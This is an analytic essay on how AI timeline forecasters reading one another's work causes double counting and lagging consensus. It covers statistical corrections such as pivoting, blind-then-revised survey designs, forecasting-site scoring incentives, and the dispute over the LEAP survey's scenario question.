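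AI models could nevertheless help test whether a forecaster who reads both a report and someone else's forecast based on it counts the same evidence twice, which is very hard to study in people. A researcher could take a model that finished training before November 2026, block its internet access, and give it METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's new date, both or neither. The dates below are invented.

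| What the model reads | Median date it gives |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2031 |
| METR's report | 2029 |
| The AI Futures Project's date | 2029 |
| Both | 2028 |

If the project's date rested only on METR's report, a careful forecaster who had already read the report would stay at 2029 after seeing the date, and an answer of 2028 would suggest double counting. But the date also reflects some judgement by the people who made it, so a small move could be justified. To test for double counting, the researcher could add a second date and tell the model that someone had simply copied it from the first. Any further move would then be a mistake.

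Even if it were given neither document, the model would have some exposure to earlier forecasts, because its training data would include years of AI timelines. It may also respond to forecasts differently from people. GPT-4.5 stayed within a point of most forecasts it was shown, while the Estimize users in the pilot closed about half the gap.

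## Working out what sequential publication does to the aggregate

When forecasters read one another's AI timelines before publishing their own, an average of ten of their dates is usually noisier than an average of ten independent forecasts would be. The average becomes biased only if something else also goes wrong, such as a bad early forecast or evidence that changes faster than forecasters revise their dates.

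### Ten forecasters with equally good evidence

Suppose ten people forecast when AI will reach a milestone. Each has a private estimate with a typical error of six years. The errors are independent, and none of the ten leans towards early or late dates. A reader then averages the estimates they publish.

The effective sample size of a set of forecasts is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as precise as the set's average. If one private estimate has a variance of 1, the effective sample size is 1 divided by the variance of the set's average. The average of ten blind forecasts has a variance of 1/10, so their effective sample size is 10.

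Now suppose the ten publish in turn, and each uses the earlier forecasts correctly. The *k*th forecast is then the average of *k* private estimates, so its variance is 1/*k*. The later of any two forecasts contains all the evidence in the earlier one. Their covariance, which measures how much their errors move together, equals the variance of the later one.

The variance of an average of *N* forecasts is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by *N*². The *k*th forecast adds its own variance once and its covariance with each of the *k* − 1 earlier forecasts twice. That comes to (2*k* − 1)/*k*, or 2 − 1/*k*. Adding this up for all the forecasters gives

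variance = (2*N* − *H*) / *N*², where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*.

For ten forecasters, *H* is about 2.93 and the variance is 0.171, so the effective sample size is 5.9. The average loses precision because it mixes the tenth forecast, which contains all the evidence, with nine that contain less. The tenth forecast alone has an effective sample size of 10.

Naive forecasters do worse. Each of them treats every earlier forecast as separate evidence and publishes the plain average of those dates and her own private estimate. When the *k*th person publishes, the average of all the published dates changes to

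(1 − 1/*k*²) × old average + (1/*k*²) × her private estimate.

The tenth person therefore moves the average by only a hundredth of the distance to her own estimate, whereas a blind forecaster would have moved it by a tenth. After *N* people have published, the *k*th private estimate has a weight of

(*N* + 1) / (*N* × *k* × (*k* + 1)).

With ten people, the first private estimate has 55 percent of the weight, the second has 18 percent and the tenth has 1 percent. The variance is the sum of the squared weights, 0.350, so the effective sample size is 2.9. With a hundred naive forecasters it would be only 3.4, and adding more could not raise it above about 3.45.

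| What the reader uses | Effective sample size | Typical error | As more people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten blind forecasts | 10 | 1.9 years | Grows with the number of people |
| Average of ten forecasts that use earlier ones correctly | 5.9 | 2.5 years | Approaches half the number of people |
| Only the last of those forecasts | 10 | 1.9 years | Grows with the number of people |
| Average of ten naive forecasts | 2.9 | 3.6 years | Never exceeds about 3.45 |
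| Only the last naive forecast | 3.3 | 3.3 years | Never exceeds about 3.45 |

All of these results are unbiased, because in every row the weights on the private estimates add up to 1 and each private estimate is right on average. But a reader who treats the ten naive forecasts as independent will expect a typical error of 1.9 years, when it is actually 3.6 years.

Accuracy is limited in a similar way when forecasters publish probabilities. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, modelled naive people who all see every earlier forecast. The crowd eventually becomes certain of an answer, but by their formula it is right only as often as one person with three independent private signals. If people give each earlier forecast half as much weight, the crowd is right as often as one person with five signals.

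Dasaratha and He also ran an experiment with 260 groups of 40 people, who took turns guessing which of two answers was correct. In half the groups, each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess, and in the other half a 75 percent chance. The last eight people in each group guessed correctly more often than people who saw no guesses. The improvement was 12.6 percent in the groups that saw fewer guesses and 5.7 percent in the groups that saw more, which is what one would expect if people count the same evidence repeatedly.

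These calculations assume that everyone's evidence is equally good. Gualdi and De Martino simulated 1,000 forecasters who learned from experience whether to copy others. The average squared error was about five times the squared spread of the forecasts when ability was most unevenly distributed, and the two were closer to equal when ability was more uniform.

The last forecast also has to be detailed enough to carry all the evidence. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (2017) examines people who publish only a choice, such as yes or no. If their private signals follow a bell curve, the evidence in their choices eventually grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. At that rate, it would take 10,000 people to double the evidence available after 10.

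### A common source that the reader cannot see

Suppose nine forecasters have seen the same unpublished draft. Each averages the date in the draft with her own equally good estimate and publishes the result. The reader sees the nine dates but not the draft.

Half of every published date comes from the draft, so averaging the dates does not reduce the error from the draft. The variance of the average is 1/4 for the draft plus 1/36 for the nine private estimates, which gives an effective sample size of 3.6, although ten people did separate work. With *n* forecasters, the effective sample size is 4*n*/(*n* + 1), which is always below 4. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) shows that a reader cannot exceed this limit even with the best possible weighting of the forecasts. A reader who also has the draft can subtract the extra copies of it and recover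 all ten estimates.

AI forecasts often arrive in bursts, as they did after METR's November report. Dasaratha and He also studied people who publish in groups, where each group has read everything the previous group published but nothing older. Even if everyone reasons perfectly, each new group of ten eventually adds only as much information as 1.9 independent forecasters. If people read several earlier groups, each new group still adds less information than four independent forecasters would, however large it is.

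### When the first estimate is wrong

If the first of the ten private estimates is 10 years too late and the others are right on average, the error in the combined date depends on how the forecasters used one another's work.

| | Error with 10 forecasters | Error with 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Blind forecasts | 1.0 year | 0.1 years |
| Correct use of earlier forecasts | 2.9 years | 0.5 years |
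| Naive use of earlier forecasts | 5.5 years | 5.1 years |

Naive forecasters can never get this error below five years, because the first estimate always keeps more than half the weight.

If the first forecaster was merely unlucky, her estimate could just as easily have been 10 years too early, and the typical errors calculated above already include that risk. The average is biased only if first estimates tend to err in one direction. That could happen if the people most excited about a new milestone are usually the first to publish a date for it.

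A misleading test result that everyone uses also biases the average, and such mistakes may be one reason AI forecasts have mostly been too low.

### When the evidence keeps moving

A consensus can also be biased because it always lags behind the evidence. Suppose new evidence moves the best estimate of a milestone's date six months earlier every quarter, and each quarter's consensus gives a weight of 0.75 to the previous consensus and 0.25 to the new evidence.

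In the first quarter, the consensus moves only a quarter of the way and ends up 4.5 months too late. The lag grows to about 12 months after a year and then settles at 18. To see why, call the settled lag *L*, the movement in the evidence each quarter *d*, and the weight on the old consensus *w*. When the evidence moves again, the old consensus is *L* + *d* behind, and the new consensus keeps a fraction *w* of that distance. So *L* = *w*(*L* + *d*), which gives

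*L* = *d* × *w* / (1 − *w*) = 6 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 18 months.

Once the lag stabilizes, it is hard to notice because the consensus moves six months every quarter, exactly as fast as the evidence. If the evidence stopped moving, the lag would shrink by 25% each quarter, and after a year it would still be almost six months.

The same formula applies without herding if a random 25% of forecasters update their dates each calendar quarter and the consensus is the average of everyone's most recent date. In any given quarter, the other 75% of forecasters' dates are then out of date.

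AI timelines have moved much faster than six months a quarter. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus community's forecast date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or roughly 18 months a quarter. If the evidence had moved steadily at that speed, a consensus with *w* = 0.75 would have been more than four and a half years behind the evidence. Nobody knows the real value of *w*, and some of the movement may have corrected old mistakes rather than followed new evidence.

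Economists have found lags of this kind in forecasts they can check. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found that individual forecasters typically react too strongly to their own news, while the consensus reacts too weakly. Both can be true because each piece of news reaches only some forecasters, and the average moves further once the others learn of it. In *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, Crowe (2010) found that consensus forecasts of economic growth gave too much weight to older public information, and that irrational individuals were not the cause. A simple adjustment reduced the errors by 5 percent.

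### Missing forecasts and missing studies

A reader can combine only the forecasts that people publish. Suppose private estimates scatter evenly around 2035 with a typical error of six years. Suppose also that everyone with an earlier date publishes it, but only half of those with later dates do, perhaps because a distant date seems less interesting to write up. The published dates will average about 2033.4. If nobody with a later date publishes, they will average 2030.2.

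Peña (2019), in *The Search for Truth through Data*, argues that updating one study at a time is a coherent way to learn which of two hypotheses is true, but shows that publication bias can make this method give wrong answers too. Selection can also bias surveys, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about their field.

Bias can arise even if everyone publishes everything. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) describes how this happens in medical research when earlier results determine whether anyone does a later study. The series as a whole is biased even though each new study is unbiased, because a series grows long only if its early results encourage people to continue.

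The "Gold Rush" example exaggerates the effect to make it visible. In it, a treatment does nothing, but researchers always follow up significant positive results, never follow up significant negative ones, and seldom follow up anything in between. A combined score above 1.96 would normally count as statistically significant.

| Studies in the series | Expected combined score when the treatment does nothing |
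|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.52 |

AI forecasting could work in a similar way. Suppose the right date is 2035, and the first results from new forecasting methods scatter around it with a typical error of six years. Other people try a method again only if its first result was earlier than 2035. The first results that get repeated average 2030.2, while the repeats average 2035. A reader who trusts only methods that have been tried twice gets an average of 2032.6, more than two years too early, even though nobody has hidden a forecast.

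Accumulation bias can go in either direction. If researchers do a third study mainly when the first two disagree, longer series will contain too many mistaken negative results and will understate a real effect. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) handles both directions with wider confidence intervals, which extend about three standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of about two. These intervals contain the true effect at least 95 percent of the time, however often people update the analysis and whatever makes them start new studies.

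For a combined AI timeline with a standard error of three years, this would widen the range from about six years on each side to about nine. The central date would not change. Wider intervals also can't correct for unpublished results, and they lose precision for no reason if earlier results didn't affect which studies people did.

### Taking the latest forecast or merging by source

The easiest correction is to use only the latest forecast from someone who has read the others. This loses no information only if each forecaster in the chain gave the previous forecast the right weight. If the tenth forecaster gives her own estimate a weight of one half instead of one tenth, the effective sample size of her forecast falls from 10 to 3.6.

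Real forecasters may well make this mistake. Reslow (2019), in *Inefficient Use of Competitors' Forecasts?*, found that people forecasting economic growth and inflation made too little use of their competitors' forecasts. When forecasters borrow little from one another, averaging their forecasts loses little precision, so a plain average is safer than the latest forecast. An average also dilutes one person's spreadsheet error, which would affect the result in full if a reader used only her forecast.

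Merging by source requires a map of who relied on what. The reader puts forecasts with a common root into one group, makes a single estimate for the group, and then combines the groups according to how much evidence each contains. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, the group counts as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.5, three forecasts count as 1.5, and no number of them can count as more than 2.

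This method assumes the reader has found all the common roots, and she usually has to guess the correlation. Some roots are easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones that forecast it soonest, so their spending and forecasts reinforce each other and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Adjusting for shared information

Even if forecasters don't copy each other, an average of their forecasts tends to give too much weight to evidence they all have. Each forecaster sensibly uses the shared evidence, so the average counts it many times but counts each piece of private evidence only once.

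Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, proved this for forecasts of company earnings. Their correction takes the current average and adds a positive multiple of its latest change. The lagging consensus described earlier shows why this can work, since rearranging its formula gives

evidence = consensus + *w* / (1 − *w*) × latest change in the consensus.

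With *w* = 0.75 the multiple is 3. If the consensus has just moved six months earlier, the evidence supports a date another 18 months earlier, and using that date removes the lag exactly. But the multiple also magnifies noise, so one odd forecast that shifts the consensus by a month would shift the corrected date by four months. Economists can estimate a suitable multiple from past earnings, but forecasters of general AI have no past outcomes to use.

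A different correction asks forecasters for a second number. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll propose asking people for their own best estimate and for the average they expect everyone else to give. Suppose shared evidence points to 2040, while the forecasters' private evidence centres on 2034 and gets a third of their weight. Their own dates then average 2038. They don't know what private evidence the others have, so their best guess is that it agrees with their own forecasts. On average, they therefore expect the others to say

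(2/3) × 2040 + (1/3) × 2038 = 2039.3.

The guesses about other people's forecasts are closer to the shared evidence than the forecasts themselves are. The difference of 1.3 years shows which way the private evidence points, so the reader moves the average forecast further in that direction. Palley and Soll call this pivoting. Their "minimal pivot" moves the average by the difference once, to 2036.7. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends moving it by twice the difference, to 2035.3. The ideal multiple is 1 divided by the product of the share of people who have private evidence and the weight they give it. In this example the ideal multiple is 3, which gives 2034, but a real reader would not know it.

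Rilling proved that, in a large crowd that fits the model, a multiple between 0 and 2 never has a larger expected squared error than the simple average. He then compared the methods on 12 datasets, including guesses about calories, grocery prices and basketball games. Doubling the difference beat the simple average on all 12 and was the best of seven methods on eight. The typical error for calories fell from 419 to 399 with the minimal pivot and to 382 with Rilling's. For one set of basketball games, the error fell only from 0.434 to 0.431.

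The model assumes that people with private evidence each have different evidence. If the best-informed AI forecasters have all read the same confidential report, Rilling's guarantee no longer holds. One of the 12 data sets came from a coin-toss test of this situation, and his method still reduced the error from 9.3 to 8.5, about the same as the minimal pivot. Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped less when a coin nearly always landed the same way, so it may also help less with forecasts of very unlikely events.

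Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that professional forecasters overreact to their own information and underreact to common information. If AI forecasters do the same, their average depends less on shared evidence than these corrections assume, and a large correction could overshoot. Pivoting also requires a survey in which forecasters give both numbers, so a reader can't apply it to dates that people simply published.

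### Five timelines corrected in several ways

Suppose we have four independent pieces of evidence about when one milestone will be reached, each with a typical error of six years. Chip orders point to 2042, interviews to 2038, a benchmark trend to 2034 and company revenue to 2030. Someone who had all four would average them and forecast 2036, with a typical error of three years. Now suppose instead that five people publish forecasts one after another.

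| Month | Forecaster | Evidence behind the forecast | Published date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Asha | Chip orders | 2042 |
| February | Ben | Asha's forecast and his interviews | 2040 |
| March | Carla | Ben's forecast and a benchmark trend | 2038 |
| April | Dev | Company revenue only | 2030 |
| May | Ella | Carla's forecast, repeated | 2038 |

Everyone who uses an earlier forecast weights it correctly, but Dev has read none of the others' forecasts, and no later forecaster has used his. The average of the published dates was 2040 at the end of March and is now 2037.6. To apply pivoting, suppose a survey also finds that the five forecasters expect one another's dates to average 2038.6.

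| Method | Result | What the method assumes here |
|---|---|---|
| Average all five dates | 2037.6 | The dates are separate and equally informative |
| Take the latest forecast | 2038 | Ella has used everyone's evidence |
| Merge into two groups, weighted equally | 2034 | Dev has as much evidence as the other four together |
| Merge into two groups, weighted 3 to 1 | 2036 | The reader knows how much evidence each group has |
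| Add half the change since March | 2036.4 | The right multiple is 0.5 |
| Add the whole change since March | 2035.2 | The right multiple is 1 |
| Minimal pivot | 2036.6 | Guesses about others reveal the shared evidence |
| Rilling's pivot | 2035.6 | The same, with a stronger correction |

Only the 3-to-1 merger recovers 2036 exactly, and it requires the most knowledge. Taking the latest forecast does slightly worse than averaging, because Ella's date contains nothing from Dev. Merging into equal groups overcorrects by two years. The change in the average and pivoting do well partly because of the invented numbers, and a multiple of 3 would have given 2030.4. Rilling's proof also requires a crowd far larger than five people.

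A reader who has only the five dates cannot choose between these assumptions, so she should report how much the answer depends on them. Suppose she starts from the simple average, gives each date a typical error of six years, and uses a bell-shaped distribution. The next table shows how her confidence changes with the correlation she assumes between the forecasters' errors.

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Typical error of the average | Chance of the milestone before 2032 |
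|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.7 years | 2% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.8 years | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.6 years | 11% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 5.4 years | 15% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 years | 18% |

The central date is the same in every row, but the chance of an early arrival differs ninefold. For someone deciding whether to prepare for the milestone before 2032, that difference matters more than whether the best single date is 2036 or 2038. A reader who learns only that Ella repeated Carla's date can already discard the row that assumes no correlation.

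## Collecting and publishing forecasts so that they stay informative

People who run surveys, forecasting websites and incident databases can record each forecast before the forecaster sees the others. Readers then have to guess much less about how far the forecasters drew on one another.

### Blind first, then revised

The procedure resembles the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, and it has four steps:

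1. Ask each person for a forecast and a short written reason before showing them anyone else's, and lock both.
2. Show everyone the other forecasts and the reasons for them.
3. Ask for a revised forecast, and ask what prompted any change.
4. Publish both rounds.

In the second step, it is better to show forecasters several individual forecasts than only the median. In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, showing the median made poor early answers harder to correct. Organisers should collect revisions within days, because a new AI model released between the rounds would also change people's minds. They should also record who saw the other forecasts and kept their own, and who never came back, since both groups look identical in a list of final dates.

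Here is an invented example with five forecasters of one milestone.

| Forecaster | Blind date | Revised date | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2029 | 2030 | Others were later |
| Ben | 2031 | 2031 | – |
| Carla | 2032 | 2032 | – |
| Dev | 2036 | 2034 | Others were earlier |
| Ella | 2042 | 2037 | Asha's reasons mentioned a test result Ella had missed |
| Average | 2034 | 2032.8 | |

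A reader who saw only the revised dates would see five people differing by at most seven years, when their own work had put them as much as 13 years apart. A reader who has both rounds and the reasons for the changes can keep Ella's change, which came from evidence, and undo Asha's and Dev's, which came from other people's dates. The average is then 2033. The reader can also see that Asha's test result now affects two of the five dates.

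### Two numbers from one forecaster

Most AI timelines are published outside two-round surveys. Someone who publishes a forecast on her own website has usually read other people's dates already, but she can still give both her independent impression, which gives no weight to other people's opinions, and her all-things-considered forecast, which does. According to *Independent impression*, an entry in a wiki on effective altruism, few people used the distinction until about 2017. Gregory Lewis then made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

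Suppose Asha and Ben each have an independent impression of 2028 and Carla has one of 2034, all based on separate and equally good evidence. Carla reads the other two forecasts and publishes only her all-things-considered date, 2030. If Dev then averages the three published dates, he gets 2028.7. If Carla had also published her independent impression, Dev could have averaged the three impressions and got 2030.

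In an example from the philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination*, a person judges that something is true, learns that most experts disagree, and concludes that the experts are probably right, although her original reasoning still seems right to her. The paper argues that groups can be more accurate when their members keep track of such impressions.

People with no view of their own can follow Clarke's advice and say whom they are deferring to and how. One forecaster, for example, wrote that they now deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research because those engineers had much more hands-on experience with the most useful AI systems.

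Some forecasters publish a single number close to their independent impression, to avoid starting a chain of deference. One of them, who put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50 percent, explained that giving weight to other people's views would make the median somewhat later and the distribution wider, but thought the difference was small. This practice protects later readers from some double counting, but they can't tell how much the number still reflects other people's views. It also gives policymakers a date that the forecaster doesn't consider the best available guess. Publishing both the independent impression and the estimate that gives weight to others, with labels, avoids both problems.

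The main objection is that nobody can say exactly where an independent impression ends. On the usual definition, a forecaster may use other people's reasons but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Emrik warned in reply to Clarke that an argument can disguise trust in the person making it, and added that the arguments we hear have already been filtered. Carla may weigh every argument fairly and still have heard only the ones her friends found convincing. She may also be unable to disregard a date she has seen, so her "own" forecast could still be anchored on it.

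These are good reasons to prefer a blind forecast where one is possible. A forecaster writes down a blind forecast on a known day, whereas an independent impression is her guess at what she would have thought without other people's influence. If she can give only an independent impression, she can make it easier to interpret by listing what she took from others, such as a model's structure, METR's doubling time or a friend's estimate of one parameter.

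### What forecasting websites do now

Metaculus already runs a version of the blind round. According to its *FAQ*, nobody can see the crowd's forecast when a question first opens, because the earliest predictions might otherwise bias later ones. In 2026, for instance, the site was still hiding the crowd's estimate of how far one named forecaster would beat the crowd in a tournament, and noted that it would appear in four days. When Metaculus changed its scoring in late 2023, the hidden period was two or three days by default and could last weeks in tournaments. Users can also choose to keep the crowd's forecast hidden after this period ends.

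The hidden period is there partly because forecasters could otherwise score well by copying the crowd. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that the crowd's forecast beats most individuals, so someone who always repeated it could get decent scores. The site's scoring rules are "proper", meaning that people do best on average by stating what they believe, but this doesn't discourage copying by someone who believes the crowd's forecast.

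The size of the reward follows from the Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. (The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.) Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla give 50, 70 and 90 percent for an event whose true chance is 70 percent. Their expected log scores are −0.693, −0.611 and −0.765, which average −0.690. Dev does no research and repeats the median of 70 percent. His expected Peer score is

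100 × (−0.611 + 0.690) ≈ 7.9.

Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question and gives zero for the time before a person's first forecast. A forecaster who waits out a three-day hidden period on a 100-day question loses only 3 percent of their reward. On a five-year question about general AI, the loss would be less than 0.2 percent.

Some questions therefore give the hidden period extra weight, sometimes 50 or even 100 percent of the total. If the score uses the same weights, Dev would earn at most about 3.9 points at 50 percent and nothing at 100 percent. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which normally count only the forecasts standing when it reveals the crowd's forecast. To calculate them, Metaculus must know what every blind forecaster had predicted, so it could publish the blind median beside the current one.

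Metaculus staff have also considered accuracy measures that leave out forecasts equal to or very close to the crowd's. That would remove the reward for copying, but it would also leave out forecasts from people who reached the same number on their own, and it might tempt people to move their forecasts a few points away from the crowd's.

Good Judgment Open's rules reward copying differently. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, whose scoring section dates from June 2024, mentions no hidden period. On the healthcare question about incidents, forecasters could see the crowd's forecast on the first day. The site ranks people by their squared error minus the crowd's median squared error. On a yes-or-no question, the median forecast also has the median squared error, so Dev would score zero for repeating the exact median, the same as for skipping the question.

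The graph on Good Judgment Open shows the average of the most recent 40 percent of forecasts rather than the median. If news has just arrived and half the crowd hasn't updated, a user who copies the graph will usually beat the median. The site tells users that the graph is not there as a "number to beat", but users who want to climb the rankings have some reason to treat it as one.

A simpler method is to score only the forecasts standing at a single deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranked people and divided $10,000 based on their forecasts as of 17 January, so nobody could gain by following the crowd after that date. People can still copy others before the deadline unless the organisers hide the crowd's forecast until then.

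RAND's forecasting site shows people how far their forecasts are from the consensus. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* lists one forecast of 33 percent beside a current consensus of 36 percent, a difference of −3 points. The consensus had risen by 7 points since that forecast, so it must have been about 29 percent when the forecaster chose 33. The forecaster had therefore gone above the consensus, although the listed difference alone suggests the opposite. Platforms should store the consensus each person saw when they answered, because researchers can't properly test for herding without it.

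### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's organisers wanted a question about general AI progress that they could eventually score, so they asked for forecasts of panellists' opinions. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios occurring.

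Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election. The pseudonymous titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then calculated how much the two numbers can differ.

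Suppose a panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 85 percent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. LEAP penalizes the square of the error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 35 percent.

If LEAP had penalized absolute error, her best answer would have been 20 percent. Working backwards from the published 23 percent with the same arithmetic shows how little a reader can learn from that number alone.

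| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't restate the task at the end. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had treated it as a request for the chance of each scenario. If most panellists did the same, 23 percent may be close to what they believed after all, but the answers don't show how many did.

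Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied to Bouchard that asking about the panel's later judgement gives the question an answer, so the institute can reward accuracy. The panel's vote can settle the question even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. His colleague Ezra Karger gave the example of a panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob how his peers will judge progress separates his own opinion from his forecast of the panel. Karger also said that the problem did not greatly affect the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the effect was not large, since the criticism concerned one question out of 18.

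By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The text now gives 23 percent as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how the panellists understood the question when they answered it.

titotal suggested asking first for the chance of each scenario, then for the chance that the panel will most often choose it, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if the respondent turned out to be right. The last two can be scored and the first records what the person believes. This is the better design. Questions about other people's views are useful, as the pivoting methods show, but only beside a person's own forecast.

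Bouchard also complained that the scenarios could anchor panellists' forecasts. Panellists had only three to choose from, and even the slow one included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Seeing this labelled "slow" might have raised their expectations of progress. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

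Murphy answered that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that other questions in the survey allowed very low answers and that he saw no mismatch with this one. Bouchard replied that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from only one version of the question.

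Bouchard is right about that, and the effect can be enormous. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this was mostly a separate problem with eliciting very small probabilities, and said LEAP was running its own framing tests.

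Even a realistic scenario can pull people's answers towards it. To test whether its slow scenario did this, LEAP could give half of a new panel a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves, and compare the two halves' answers.

### What to print beside an incident figure

To use an incident figure safely, later forecasters need four details published beside it. The table shows these details for an invented database that recorded 312 incidents in 2026.

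| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | One entry per event, however many people it harmed; no near-harms |
| Cut-off date | Events of 2026 that editors had added by 15 January 2027 |
| Exposure measure | 1.2 billion monthly users, from company reports, or 0.26 incidents per million users |
| Earlier figures used | 2025 total: 280 on 15 January 2026, since revised to 301 |

The last row lets readers compare the two years at the same age. The 2026 total of 312 is 11 percent higher than the 2025 total of 280 at that age. Comparing 312 with the revised 2025 total of 301 would understate growth at 4 percent, because the revised total includes an extra year of late reports. Late reports will raise the 2026 total too.

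Counting rules matter even for harms that governments have long recorded. Metaculus gives the example of the world's homicide rate in 2021, which one source put at 5.8 per 100,000 people and another at 5.0. A forecast of 5.8 would be right by the first source and 16 percent too high by the second. AI incidents are much harder to define than homicides.

The cut-off date can also affect whether a forecast counts as right. Unless a question says otherwise, Good Judgment Open uses the first figures released and ignores later revisions. If it asked whether the invented database would record more than 325 incidents in 2026, and the first total released was 325 or fewer, the answer would be no, even if late reports raised the total to 340.

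Anyone who publishes an incident forecast should list the earlier figures they used as data separately from any earlier forecasts they had read. For example, if the hackathon team had seen another group's forecast for 2030, readers would need to know that before treating the two forecasts as independent.

### What it costs

Hiding the crowd's forecast makes individuals less accurate, as it did on Estimize, even when it makes their average more accurate. A person who has to act on her own forecast should therefore use her revised one, while readers who want to combine many people's views should use the blind ones. The procedure collects both, so the main drawback for either group is the extra time. A busy expert may not return for a second round, though, so an organiser who can collect only one forecast from each person should choose the blind one.

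Readers also want one current number, and publishing more numbers creates more ways to be misquoted. The AI Futures Project publishes a scenario's year, a model's output and different people's medians. In January 2026, it complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles about its revisions, including one in the *Guardian* headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

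A publisher can limit the confusion by deciding in advance which number goes in the headline. The median of the latest blind round is a sensible choice for a group. For one person, the headline number should be her all-things-considered forecast, since that is her best guess. The other numbers can go directly underneath.

However, a blind median goes out of date, and AI timelines have recently moved by years within months. Organisers can repeat the survey every quarter, but people who took part last time will have seen the results. To measure the effect of this, organisers can recruit a large pool at the start and randomly assign the round in which each member joins. If newcomers and returning members give different dates in the same week, the difference is an estimate of how much taking part has changed people's answers.

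No procedure can make people forget a famous forecast. LEAP began in June 2025, five months after Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. *Introducing LEAP* quotes him along with the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and many of the AI experts on the panel must already have known such predictions. Organisers can hide panellists' answers from one another, but they can't hide Amodei's prediction. If everyone gives his date some weight, any error in it will affect all their answers, like an error in the unpublished draft that nine forecasters had all read, and adding more panellists won't remove it.

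Organisers can at least ask people which forecasts they remember, and compare the answers of those who name a date with the answers of those who don't. They can also ask about quantities that have no famous forecast, such as the number of healthcare incidents next quarter or the score on a benchmark released last week. If people answer these questions without seeing each other's answers, their forecasts will be closer to independent. The questions will also resolve soon enough to show whose judgement deserves weight on the long timelines.
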